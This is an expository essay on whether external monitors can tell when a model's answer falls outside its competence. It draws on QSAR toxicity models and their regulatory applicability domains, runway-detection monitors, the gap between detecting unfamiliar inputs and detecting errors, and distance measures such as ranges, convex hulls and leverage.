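# Can an external monitor tell when a model is outside its competence?

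## What an external monitor sees and what it has to judge

An external monitor is a separate check on whether to trust an AI model's answer to a particular input. It receives the model's inputs, and sometimes its answers, but not the model's weights, its activations or the probabilities it assigns to its answers. Chemists have used such checks on toxicity models since the early 2000s, and engineers now build them for language models and for the camera systems of vehicles and robots.

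Such checks are useful because a model returns an answer to any correctly formatted input, even if its training has not prepared it for that input. Suppose a laboratory has built a toxicity model from anilines, compounds in which a nitrogen group is attached to a benzene ring, and a user enters an alcohol. *The VEGA Tool to Check the Applicability Domain Gives Greater Confidence* (Danieli, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) uses this pairing as an example of an unreasonable use. The software still converts the alcohol into numbers, applies its formula and prints a toxicity value that looks just like the value for an aniline. Classifiers have the same problem. *ToxLens* (Strømme, de Sá and Ascher, 2026) points out that developers commonly force them to label every molecule toxic or non-toxic, even one far from the training data.

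Danieli and colleagues also document a real case, though it concerns a physical property rather than toxicity. They used a model to predict the Henry's law constant, which describes how readily a substance passes from water into air, for the industrial chemical diethylnitrosamine. The model predicted −4.94 on a logarithmic scale, and the measured value is −5.44. None of the similar compounds the software found for comparison contained a nitrosamine group, the feature that gives the molecule its name. By contrast, a toxicity model's training data held two compounds with a similarity to the herbicide trifluralin above 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. That model predicted that the highest dose of trifluralin that does no observable harm to the liver is 2.34 log units, and the measured value is 2.19.

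### Models, representations and competence

A model here is a function that developers have fitted to a training set, which is a set of examples with known answers. Much of the evidence on external monitoring concerns quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSARs), which are models that predict a property of a substance from its chemical structure. *The predictivity of QSARs for toxicity* (Cronin, Basiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a QSAR as having three elements. The first is measurements, such as results of the Ames test, which detects whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. The second is descriptors, which are numbers such as molecular weight that software calculates from the structure. The third is a statistical relationship between the two, which was a linear regression in the 1960s and may be a neural network today. Some QSARs are fitted to five or ten molecules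 and others to many thousands. Drug companies use them to improve candidate compounds, and European chemicals law encourages them as an alternative to animal testing (Toplak, Močnik and colleagues, *Assessment of Machine Learning Reliability Methods for Quantifying the Applicability Domain*, 2014).

An input's representation is the list of numbers that stands for it. ToxLens, for instance, represents each atom of a molecule with 134 numbers and the whole molecule with a further 3,190. Of those 3,190, 1,024 form a fingerprint, a string of ones and zeros that records which small clusters of neighbouring atoms occur in the molecule. A monitor also needs a representation, which can differ from the model's. If it used only the fingerprint, it could not distinguish two molecules with the same fingerprint, even if the model treats them differently.

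To say that a model is competent on an input, one first has to say how large a mistake is acceptable. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, make this precise. Let x be the input, y the true answer and ŷ the model's answer. An error function E(y, ŷ) measures the size of the mistake. For a numerical prediction it might be the absolute difference, and for a classification it might be 0 when the class is right and 1 when it is wrong. The user then chooses a tolerance δ, and the model is competent at x if

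E(y, ŷ) < δ.

The model's competence is the set of all inputs on which its error is within a chosen tolerance. Its error on diethylnitrosamine was 0.50 log units, so the molecule lies inside the model's competence at a tolerance of 1 log unit but outside it at 0.3.

Nobody knows y when the model is in use, so the monitor can only estimate the probability, given x, that the error is below δ. Rajendran and LeVine add a second threshold, ε, and count the model as competent at x when this probability exceeds ε. The tolerance δ limits the size of an acceptable error, and ε is how sure the user wants to be that the error is within that limit.

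A model's average error on a test set does not show how likely the model is to be wrong about a particular molecule (Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues, *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, 2017). The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), which is guidance for regulators, also warns that even a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions, and it asks assessors to examine each prediction separately. They check, among other things, whether the substance lies in the model's applicability domain, the region of chemical structures and predicted values in which the model is supposed to reach a given reliability.

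### What a monitor may use

Monitors differ most in the information available to them. Some use only the input. Klingspohn and colleagues call the resulting scores novelty measures. These measures compare the descriptors of a new molecule with those of the training molecules, and use neither the training labels nor the classifier under examination. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes similar monitors for images, built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress the training images and rebuild them. If the autoencoder rebuilds a new image badly, the monitor treats that image as abnormal.

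Once the monitor also has the answer, it can check whether the answer is plausible for that input. VEGA, the chemical software that Danieli and colleagues tested, compares the predicted value with the measured values of the most similar substances. They disagreed for diethylnitrosamine, which lowered VEGA's overall score for that prediction.

A record of past results gives a monitor information about the model's own mistakes, not just the spread of its training data. VEGA checks how well the model did on the most similar substances, and it found an error of 0.765 for the closest neighbour of diethylnitrosamine. OPERA, another collection of QSAR models, provides the data for such a check. According to a National Toxicology Program presentation (2023), each OPERA prediction comes with the five nearest neighbours and their measured and predicted values.

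A monitor can also learn from a record of a model's past right and wrong decisions. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) did this for guardrails, the classifiers that screen text sent to AI services for harmful requests and attempted attacks. They ran three guardrails on 13 public datasets and recorded whether each decision was right. They then used these records to build a second model that uses only the text and the guardrail's decision to estimate the probability that the decision is correct.

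Other models also provide evidence. The OECD framework treats agreement between predictions as a sign of reliability if the models are independent, meaning they differ in training data, technique or descriptors. It cites an international guideline on mutagenic impurities in medicines that requires two predictions, one from expert rules and one from a statistical model. The framework's second edition adds a standard format for reporting results based on several predictions.

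Finally, a monitor may read the model itself: its class probabilities, the spread of answers across an ensemble, or the values in its hidden layers. Scores based on these are called confidence measures. Klingspohn and colleagues expect them to be the stronger predictors of error, because mistakes are frequent near the boundary where a classifier switches from one class to the other, and locating that boundary requires information from the classifier.

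Here, a monitor is external if it works from any combination of inputs, answers, past results and other models, without reading the model's internals or its internal probabilities. Ferreira and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any monitor that is a separate component from the model, even one that reads the model's hidden layers.

Someone might have to monitor a model without access to its internals, or choose to, for several reasons. The most obvious is that the model is closed. Faulkner and colleagues note that commercial guardrails are often proprietary services that return only a decision, with no usable confidence score. Privacy rules may also forbid the operator's staff to read customers' texts, so nobody can grade the decisions by hand.

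Another reason to use an external monitor is independence from the model's supplier. A separate safety team can build the monitor after the model is finished and change it without retraining the model. Ferreira and colleagues count this as an advantage over models that learn to reject inputs themselves. They also see value in having people with different expertise work on the model and the monitor. The drawback is that a monitor that uses only the inputs can't account for differences between models. Two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so one may be right on an input where the other is wrong. The monitor gives both networks the same score on that input, so it misjudges one of them.

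One monitor may also have to serve many models. A check on inputs alone transfers directly to any model with the same training set. It is less clear whether monitors that learn from past results transfer too. Faulkner and colleagues built a separate monitor for each guardrail because each guardrail makes its own pattern of mistakes. But they cite earlier work in which a single monitor, trained on the answers of several language models, also worked on others. That monitor's probability estimates became less accurate when the type of data changed.

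Even a user with full access may want an external check. In *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations*, Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026) used two leading methods to estimate the uncertainty of QSAR predictions, then applied a check based only on structural similarity. In most of their datasets, the check identified molecules whose uncertainty estimates were less reliable.

### Measuring how good a monitor is

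A monitor may return a yes or no, a score that ranks answers from most to least doubtful, or a probability of error. Most of the relevant studies evaluate the ranking. In a hypothetical example, a model answers ten questions and gets two wrong. The monitor gives each answer an alarm score, and the two wrong answers get the highest and fourth-highest scores.

The usual summary of such a ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen right one. There are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The wrong answer in first place outranks all eight right ones, and the wrong answer in fourth place outranks six, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. (Toxicity papers also use AUROC for the model's own task of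 ranking toxic molecules above harmless ones. The figure of 0.83 that Strømme and colleagues report for ToxLens is of that kind and does not measure a monitor.)

To act on the scores, the user needs a threshold above which the monitor rejects an answer. Coverage is the share of answers the monitor accepts.

| Answers rejected | Coverage | Wrong among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2 of 10 (20%) |
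| The two with the highest scores | 80% | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| The four with the highest scores | 60% | 0 of 6 (0%) |

To remove the last mistake, the monitor also has to reject two correct answers. Real trade-offs can be much harsher. The three guardrails that Faulkner and colleagues studied were wrong on 31 to 42% of inputs, averaged over the datasets. To bring the error rate among accepted decisions down to 15%, the best monitors had to reject roughly half of all decisions for one guardrail and more than 60% for another.

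Coverage is of little use without the error rate. Cronin and colleagues entered a neural network in a blind trial of Ames test predictions, with about 12,000 chemicals for training and 1,589 for testing. The network gave an answer for 99.5% of the test chemicals. It correctly identified 20.0% of the mutagenic ones and 79.3% of the others, an average of just under 50%, which is no better than chance. They give several possible causes, including predictions outside the applicability domain, unsuitable descriptors and neglect of metabolism, so we can't assume that a monitor could have prevented the failure.

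### The argument for external monitoring

The claim that an external monitor can tell when a model is outside its competence depends on four premises.

1. **Error depends on something visible in the input.** In the diethylnitrosamine case this is plausible, because the unfamiliar chemical group is there in the structure. Other errors leave no such trace. Cronin and colleagues guess that the Ames results in their trial were only about 70% reproducible, and no inspection of a molecule will reveal that the laboratory's result for it was a fluke. An input can also be unusual and still get a correct answer, which is why being out of distribution (coming from a different source than the training data) is not the same as being out of model scope (getting a wrong answer).

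2. **The monitor's representation captures it.** Common descriptors do not distinguish between stereoisomers, molecules with the same atoms and bonds in a different spatial arrangement, although their biological effects can differ greatly. A monitor that relies on such descriptors cannot separate them, whatever formula it uses for distance. The OECD framework cautions that general similarity scores may be insufficient for a related reason: a fragment that is decisive for one property may be irrelevant to another.

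3. **The monitor has a suitable reference set.** It needs the training data, or a record of graded answers, and these have to be relevant to the inputs that now arrive. For some commercial QSARs the underlying studies are confidential. Faulkner and colleagues had no graded decisions from real customers and used public datasets as a substitute. They tested each monitor on a dataset that had played no part in building it, and the results varied sharply from one dataset to the next.

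4. **Someone can set an alarm threshold that holds in use.** Danieli and colleagues concede that arbitrary thresholds decide who is inside an applicability domain when the underlying measure is a distance. The OECD framework prescribes none, partly because scientists have not agreed on any. A good AUROC is no help with this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every alarm score fell by the same amount when the monitor went into service, the AUROC would stay exactly where it was, and the old threshold would let through answers that it used to stop.

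## Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers are different things

Engineers have built monitors to detect three different things: inputs outside the conditions that the designers declared for the system, inputs from a different source than the training data, and inputs that the model gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) traces these targets to research communities that worked largely apart. The paper then applies all three to one task, finding the runway in a picture taken from a landing aircraft.

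### Three targets

The operational design domain is a list of declared operating conditions that people write before the system goes into service. The idea comes from car safety and has spread to aviation, where EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within its declared domain. Dario and colleagues' list for the runway task has four conditions: the runway has distinctive markings, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, the whole runway is visible, and the aircraft lands in clear daylight without fog or rain. The approach cone is a set of numerical ranges. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and may not roll more than 10 degrees to either side. Position and attitude sensors can show whether the aircraft is inside the cone without using the training data or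 the model.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the other two targets formally. Let D_ID be the set of all inputs that come from the same distribution as the training set. An input x is out of distribution if it is not in D_ID. Now let f(x) be the model's answer and Ω(x) the true answer. The model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right,

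D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

and x is out of model scope if f(x) ≠ Ω(x). For a classifier, the scope is the same thing as its competence. If the developers train a second network on the same data, D_ID stays where it was, but D_f will probably change.

Papers use the term "out-of-model-scope" differently. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* defines an out-of-model-scope monitor as one that reads the model's hidden layers or outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies the term to inputs for which the model's internal representation lacks the features it needs for the task. Here the term means only that the model's answer is wrong, regardless of how a monitor might detect the error.

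An input can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others. Developers are supposed to collect training data that match the declared conditions, but when Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 training images for their runway detector, they found only 7,868 (64%) inside the approach cone. For a network trained on the full set, the other 4,344 would have been in distribution but outside the declared conditions.

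### What a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss

Suppose a model answers 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. It gets 30 of the unfamiliar inputs and 90 of the familiar ones wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Familiar | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| All | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliarity rejects exactly the 100 inputs in the top row, which removes 30 of the 120 errors along with 70 correct answers. The error rate among accepted answers falls only from 12% to 10%. Unfamiliarity does predict errors in this example, since the model errs on 30% of unfamiliar inputs and 10% of familiar ones. But most of the inputs are familiar, so most of the errors occur on familiar inputs.

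This monitor's AUROC is also much higher for detecting unfamiliar inputs (1) than for detecting errors (0.59, counting ties as one half). A perfect detector of errors would reject the 120 inputs in the "Wrong" column, but its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs would be only 0.60. Ranking the two monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs would therefore favor the one that is worse at detecting errors.

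In general, if a share π of inputs is unfamiliar, and the model's error rate is a on those and b on the rest, the perfect detector of unfamiliarity catches a fraction

πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

of the errors. Here that is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.09), or one quarter. Better engineering cannot raise it, because the detector is already perfect at its own task.

The two tasks also have different best scores. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma on hypothesis testing to show that the best score for out-of-distribution detection is the likelihood ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x). This ratio measures how much more probable the input is under the unfamiliar distribution than under the training distribution, and it depends on neither the model nor the true answer. For detecting errors, the same lemma gives the probability that the model is wrong given x, or any score that ranks inputs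 in the same order. The two best scores rank inputs the same way only if the probability of error always increases with the likelihood ratio.

A monitor that has only the training data cannot compute even the likelihood ratio, because it does not know the foreign distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to methods that estimate only p_id(x), the probability of an input under the training distribution. In general, knowing p_id(x) gives no information about the ratio.

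### The case for scoring monitors on errors

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) treated detecting wrong answers and detecting unfamiliar inputs as two related problems, and used the same score for both, the probability that a classifier gives to its top class. Research then split up, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) counted four separate fields working on detecting classifier failures, each with its own metrics and baselines.

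Guérin and colleagues argued in the same year that detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a stand-in for detecting errors. The substitution assumes that a network's competence covers exactly what its training data contain. A stand-in is useful when the real target is hard to measure, but errors are easy to measure on a test set because the correct answers are known.

They also objected that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. They took a network that classified 93.7% of a set of small photographs correctly and brightened the photographs in three steps. Its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, but it is not obvious at which step the photographs went out of distribution. A survey of the field, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), leaves the choice of distribution to the application. It also gives a second definition, in which the target is any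 input to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize", so the target again depends on the model's errors. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found a problem in a standard test suite for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The images that the suite counts as far out of distribution included a re-encoded copy of a picture from ImageNet's own validation set.

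Guérin and colleagues tested how much the distinction matters in practice using three image collections: CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which contain small photographs of objects and animals, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. They paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets showed classes the network had never learned, three were distorted by brightness, blur or coarse pixels, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. They tested each pairing with two network architectures, for a total of 54 scenarios.

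They first simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using the known source of each image. Such a detector works best on new classes, since a network that has no category for frogs cannot classify a frog correctly. Even there, the median share of errors it caught was below 93%, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. For distorted and attacked images, the detector caught a smaller share of errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

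The share of errors that the perfect detector catches depends heavily on the mixture of images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of these networks has 93% accuracy on CIFAR10, which is a 7% error rate. If the network's error rate on new classes is 100%, the formula above gives a catch rate of 93% when half of all images show new classes, and 13% when one image in a hundred does. A system in ordinary use is likely to be closer to the second mixture.

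Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors in pairs across the 54 scenarios, once by how well they detected foreign images and once by how well they detected errors. All six read the network's hidden layers or class scores, so none is external in the sense used here, but the question of how to score a monitor is the same. The results differed. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, records the range of hidden-layer values that the training images produce and rejects anything outside it. It clearly caught the largest share of errors, but the comparison on foreign images did not show this. The benefit of ReAct, which clips extreme values in the network before computing a score, was also easiest to see when errors were the target. The tests measured which monitor in a pair was better, not by how much. They show that the ranking changes, but not that it reverses.

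The experiments also suggest that a monitor's reference data should exclude training examples that the model itself gets wrong, although monitors commonly treat all of the training data as safe. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out of the reference data for a simple version of Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%. The gain is small, but excluding the images takes almost no extra work, and an external monitor could do it too if it had a record of the model's answers on the training set.

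Test sets can still include unfamiliar inputs. Dang and colleagues score monitors on how well they detect a model's errors, but they include new classes, distortions and attacks because errors are more likely on these inputs.

Some researchers want a detector to measure only unfamiliarity. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, say that a good detector should separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones equally well whether or not the model classified the familiar ones correctly. The perfect detector in the invented example meets that standard. Such a measure can help in deciding when to collect new training data, but on its own it is a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

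One could also keep both targets and score each separately. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept an answer only if the input passes a threshold for familiarity and the answer passes another for confidence. They motivate this with two networks trained on CIFAR-100 by different recipes. One was better at flagging its own mistakes on familiar photographs and the other at recognising handwritten digits as foreign, so the better choice depended on the target. Adding a familiarity score helped notably when the foreign images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. Their evaluation counts every accepted foreign input as a failure, which is correct for new classes but would be wrong for a foggy picture that the model classifies correctly.

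### Runways, fog and blur

The landing study measures all three kinds of monitor by the errors they catch. Dario and colleagues removed the training images outside the approach cone, then trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They used another 1,458 images of five runways for validation and tested the detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways it had not seen. They counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or placed its box too loosely around the real one. By this strict standard, it was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

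The monitor for operating conditions checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach cone. It could not check the weather, because the dataset does not record it. The out-of-distribution monitor computed four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejected any image for which one or more of these was extreme compared with the training images. Both monitors are external, but the out-of-model-scope monitor, a version of Outside-the-Box, needs access to the network's internals.

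| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Right but rejected | Wrong among rejected | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Out of distribution | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Out of model scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

The first two columns of figures are shares of all test images, and the last two are calculated from them. If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of its rejections would be justified. The two external monitors did barely better, at 22% and 21%. On these images, the detector was only slightly more likely to fail when the aircraft was outside the approach cone or the picture had unusual brightness.

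Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together caught about half of the errors, and that the combined gain was nearly the sum of the separate gains. They take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But the three monitors together also rejected 41% of all images, and random rejection at that rate would have caught about 41% of the errors. The researchers themselves conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

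In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. Under medium defocus blur, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image. It therefore caught all of the detector's errors, which occurred on 42.1% of the images, but it also rejected the 57.9% that the detector got right.

The difference between detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong answers is clearest in fog. Under the heaviest fog, the detector was still right on 70.7% of images, and the monitor rejected 94.7%. The declared conditions exclude fog, so the monitor should have rejected every image if its job was to detect unfamiliar inputs, but most of its rejections were mistakes if its job was to detect errors. Dario and colleagues consider such caution acceptable because degraded images are rare in practice, and it may well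 be acceptable for an aircraft with a human pilot ready to take over.

Frosted blur had the opposite effect. At medium strength it raised the detector's error rate to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected only 19.4% of the images, about as many as when they were clean, and caught less than a sixth of the errors. The images were unfamiliar in a way that affected the detector but hardly changed the four properties. The monitor failed here because its representation of the images was too poor, not because it had the wrong target, so a better representation might fix the problem.

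### Far from the data and still answerable

Fog leaves a picture fairly close to the training images. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, constructed a harder case, in which inputs lie well away from all the training data and yet the data settle many of the answers. Their function is

f(x, y) = sin(x² + y²).

The training set has 1,200 points in a quarter-ring around the origin, at distances r between 1 and 2.2. The test queries lie further out, at r between 2.2 and 4.

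The value depends only on u = x² + y² = r², and the training points cover u from 1 to 4.84. The sine repeats every 2π, or about 6.28, so if subtracting a whole number of periods from a query's u brings it into that range, the training data already contain its answer. A query at r = 3 has u = 9, and 9 − 6.28 = 2.72, which is in the range. A query at r = 2.4 is much closer to the training data, but its u is 5.76, and no number of periods brings that into the range.

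The settled queries form two bands, with u from 7.28 to 11.12 and from 13.57 to 16. The bands cover 6.27 of the 11.16 units that the queries span, or 56.2%, and contain 56.3% of the sampled queries. On average, the settled queries were further from their nearest training point than the unsettled ones, at 1.16 against 0.82. A monitor that uses distance as its alarm therefore ranks the two groups backwards, giving the settled query the higher alarm in 69% of pairs of a settled and an unsettled query.

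Whether this is a failure of the monitor depends on the model being monitored. Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble of six neural networks on the same points. Its average error was 4.43 on the settled queries and 4.21 on the others, although the function's values always lie between −1 and 1. The ensemble was very inaccurate on every kind of distant query, so an alarm would have been correct to reject them all. The other model searched through formulas built from a fixed list of operations. It recovered the exact formula, sin(x² + y²), and its error on the settled queries was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. The same alarm would reject this model's correct answers.

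One obvious objection is that a monitor can recognise that r = 3 is settled only if it knows that the function repeats and how often. A monitor that knew the whole formula could answer the query without the model. To a related complaint, that whoever chose the list of operations built the answer into it, Rocha and colleagues reply that neural networks also have built-in assumptions, spread across the architecture and training procedure where they are hard to inspect. The list did matter, since without the sine the search returned a wrong formula that fitted the training data far less well. Their reply defends the formula search, but it doesn't help someone monitoring a runway detector, for which nobody has a formula.

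A monitor could also have only part of the rule. For a model that forecasts electricity demand, the monitor's information could include the fact that demand follows a weekly cycle, but not the demand at any hour. The monitor could then compare a new Tuesday morning with earlier Tuesday mornings, instead of treating each later date as further from the data. It would still need some of the model's past answers to check whether the model had learned the weekly cycle.

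### When checking the input is enough

Ferreira and colleagues surveyed monitors for perception systems. They consider monitors that check only inputs to be effective when the operating conditions are clearly defined and the model is reliably free of errors within them. Otherwise, they recommend methods fitted to the particular model.

The formula for the share of errors caught shows why the second requirement matters. If the model never errs on familiar inputs, b is zero and a perfect detector of unfamiliarity catches every error, which would be all 30 in the invented example. The runway detector meets the first requirement, because its approach cone is a set of numerical ranges that anyone can check. It fails the second, because it was wrong on 19.6% of the images inside the cone. Chemistry has a similar problem with activity cliffs, which are pairs of nearly identical molecules with very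 different activity. A model can be badly wrong about one of these molecules even when it closely resembles the training data.

Reliability on familiar inputs does not prevent false alarms. In the invented example, the monitor would still reject 70 correct answers. That number depends on a, the error rate on unfamiliar inputs, and falls to zero only if the model is always wrong on them. The model is always wrong on new classes. For example, a street-scene model with no category for dogs cannot label a dog correctly. It is much less likely to be wrong when only the weather, lighting or camera changes. Yet Ferreira and colleagues report that traditional image processing is good at spotting those changes, along with sensor defects, and poor at spotting new classes or familiar objects in an unfamiliar form, such as pedestrians in winter clothes when the detector was trained in summer. Methods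 that learn a representation of the training images are more likely to detect such classes and forms.

Developers also try to reduce a model's errors on unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues note that many users would rather have a model that handles noisy images, or scans from another hospital, than one that only flags them as different. If retraining cut the errors on the 100 unfamiliar inputs from 30 to 5, the same perfect detector would reject 95 correct answers to catch the 5 wrong ones.

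## How distance from the training data is measured

A monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs needs a way to measure how unfamiliar an input is. Chemists have many such measures and, in the European Union, a legal reason to use them. A company there can submit a QSAR prediction in place of a laboratory test only if the substance lies in the model's applicability domain.

### How the applicability domain became a legal condition

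In November 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five principles for QSARs used in regulation. Under the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), a model should have a defined endpoint (the property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of how well it fits and predicts, and, if possible, a mechanistic interpretation. A model needs a defined domain because QSARs are simplifications that are reliable only for certain structures, properties and mechanisms of action. The principles did not explain how to find the domain's boundary but recommended further work.

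Three years later, the OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007) reviewed the available methods and their weaknesses. One of its examples is a model that predicts the narcotic effect of alcohols from their molecular weight, fitted to ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol. Pentanol is inside the domain because it belongs to the same family and its weight is between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol and octanol are outside because their weights are beyond the range of the fitted alcohols. Caution about the ends of a series has some basis. The toxicity of aldehydes, for example, follows log Kow (a measure of how much more readily a substance dissolves in an oily solvent than in water), but this relationship breaks down above ten carbon atoms because the mechanism changes.

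The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, which covers substances made in quantities above one tonne a year, gave companies a strong incentive to use such models. In *Critical assessment of QSAR models of environmental toxicity against Tetrahymena pyriformis* (2008), Tetko, Sushko and colleagues reported early estimates that companies would have to register more than 30,000 substances and that testing them would cost €5 billion over 11 years. Article 13 of the law, *General requirements for generation of information on intrinsic properties of substances*, requires companies to avoid tests on vertebrates whenever possible when they assess human toxicity, and lists QSARs among the alternatives.

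*Annex XI General Rules for Adaptation of the Standard Testing Regime* (2020) sets four conditions for replacing a test with a QSAR result. The model must be scientifically valid, the substance must fall within its applicability domain, the result must be adequate for classifying the substance or assessing its risk, and the company must document the method. The European Chemicals Agency explains how to meet these conditions in *How to use and report (Q)SARs* (2025). The conditions are likely to stay in force for now, because The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) reports no prospect of major changes to REACH in the near future.

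The OECD published the second edition of its assessment framework for regulators in 2024. As in the first edition, a usable prediction needs a correct input, a substance within the model's domain, a reliable result and an outcome that suits the regulatory purpose. The definition of the domain should be detailed enough for an assessor to tell where a particular substance lies, though the framework does not prescribe a formula. If software determines where the substance lies, the assessor should be able to verify the result independently.

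If a substance is clearly outside the domain, the assessor should normally disregard the prediction. One exception is when nobody can test the substance but the regulator still needs a number. Near the boundary, the decision depends on other evidence, such as how well the model predicts similar substances. New measurements on similar substances can also support a prediction for a substance that is formally outside the domain.

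Many published models have no stated domain. Evangelista and Papa (2025), in *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, examined 86 models, published from 2010 to 2024, that predict whether chemicals disrupt the thyroid hormone system. They found no explicit domain for 32 of them (37%) and called this alarming. Some of the 32 have an obvious implicit limit. For example, one team fitted two models to 22 polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) and applied them only to other PCBs. The models that did define a domain most often used leverage, a measure of distance from the centre of the training data.

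### Ranges, boxes and hulls

The simplest domain is a range for each descriptor. A molecule with descriptor values x₁, x₂ and so on is inside if

minⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxⱼ for every descriptor j,

where minⱼ and maxⱼ are the lowest and highest values of that descriptor in the training set. With one descriptor the domain is an interval, with two a rectangle, and with more a box. The same rule works for counts of molecular fragments. A Strasbourg group in the study by Tetko and colleagues recorded how often each fragment in its regression model occurred in the training molecules. If any count for a new molecule was outside the recorded range, the group set its distance from the training data to infinity.

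A box can contain large empty regions. Suppose two descriptors rise together, so that the training molecules lie along the diagonal from (1, 1) to (10, 10). A molecule at (1, 10) is inside the box even though no training molecule resembles it. Modellers can reduce the problem by replacing the descriptors with their principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of them, so that the box lines up with the diagonal.

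With many descriptors, a box can also be too strict. If a molecule from the same source as the training data has a 99% chance of falling within each of 50 independent ranges, its chance of falling within all of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The box would reject about 39% of such molecules.

The convex hull removes the empty corners. It is the smallest convex region that contains every training point, and on two descriptors it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. A new point x is inside if it is a weighted average of the training points xᵢ:

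x = Σ λᵢxᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1.

The full hull becomes very slow to calculate as the number of descriptors grows. It is also useless when there are too few molecules. With 86 molecules and 100 descriptors, the hull is flat, just as three points in a room define only a triangle, so almost every new molecule falls outside it.

Neither the range nor the convex hull can detect a gap in the middle of the data. If six training molecules have the values 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11 on a single descriptor, both methods give the interval from 1 to 11. A molecule at 6 counts as inside even though the nearest training molecules are 3 units away, while a molecule at 11.5 counts as outside even though the nearest is only half a unit away.

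### Leverage

Leverage measures distance from the centre of the training data, adjusted for how widely each descriptor varies and how the descriptors are correlated. Let X be a matrix with one row for each training molecule, containing its descriptors and an extra 1 for the model's intercept. Let x be the new molecule's descriptors in the same format, written as a column. The leverage is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

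For a model with one descriptor and an intercept, this reduces to

h = 1/N + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where N is the number of training molecules and x̄ is their mean.

The six training points have a mean of 6, and their squared distances from it are 25, 16, 9, 9, 16 and 25, which add up to 100. The leverage at 6 is therefore 1/6 + 0, or 0.17, the lowest possible for this training set. The leverage at 11.5 is 1/6 + 5.5²/100, or 0.47.

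If the true relationship is linear and measurements scatter around it with variance σ², the error of a new linear regression prediction at a point with leverage h has variance exactly σ²(1 + h). The typical error is therefore about 12% larger at 11.5 (√1.47 ≈ 1.21) than at 6 (√1.17 ≈ 1.08).

The average leverage of the training molecules is (K + 1)/N, where K is the number of descriptors. The customary warning level is three times that average:

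h* = 3(K + 1)/N.

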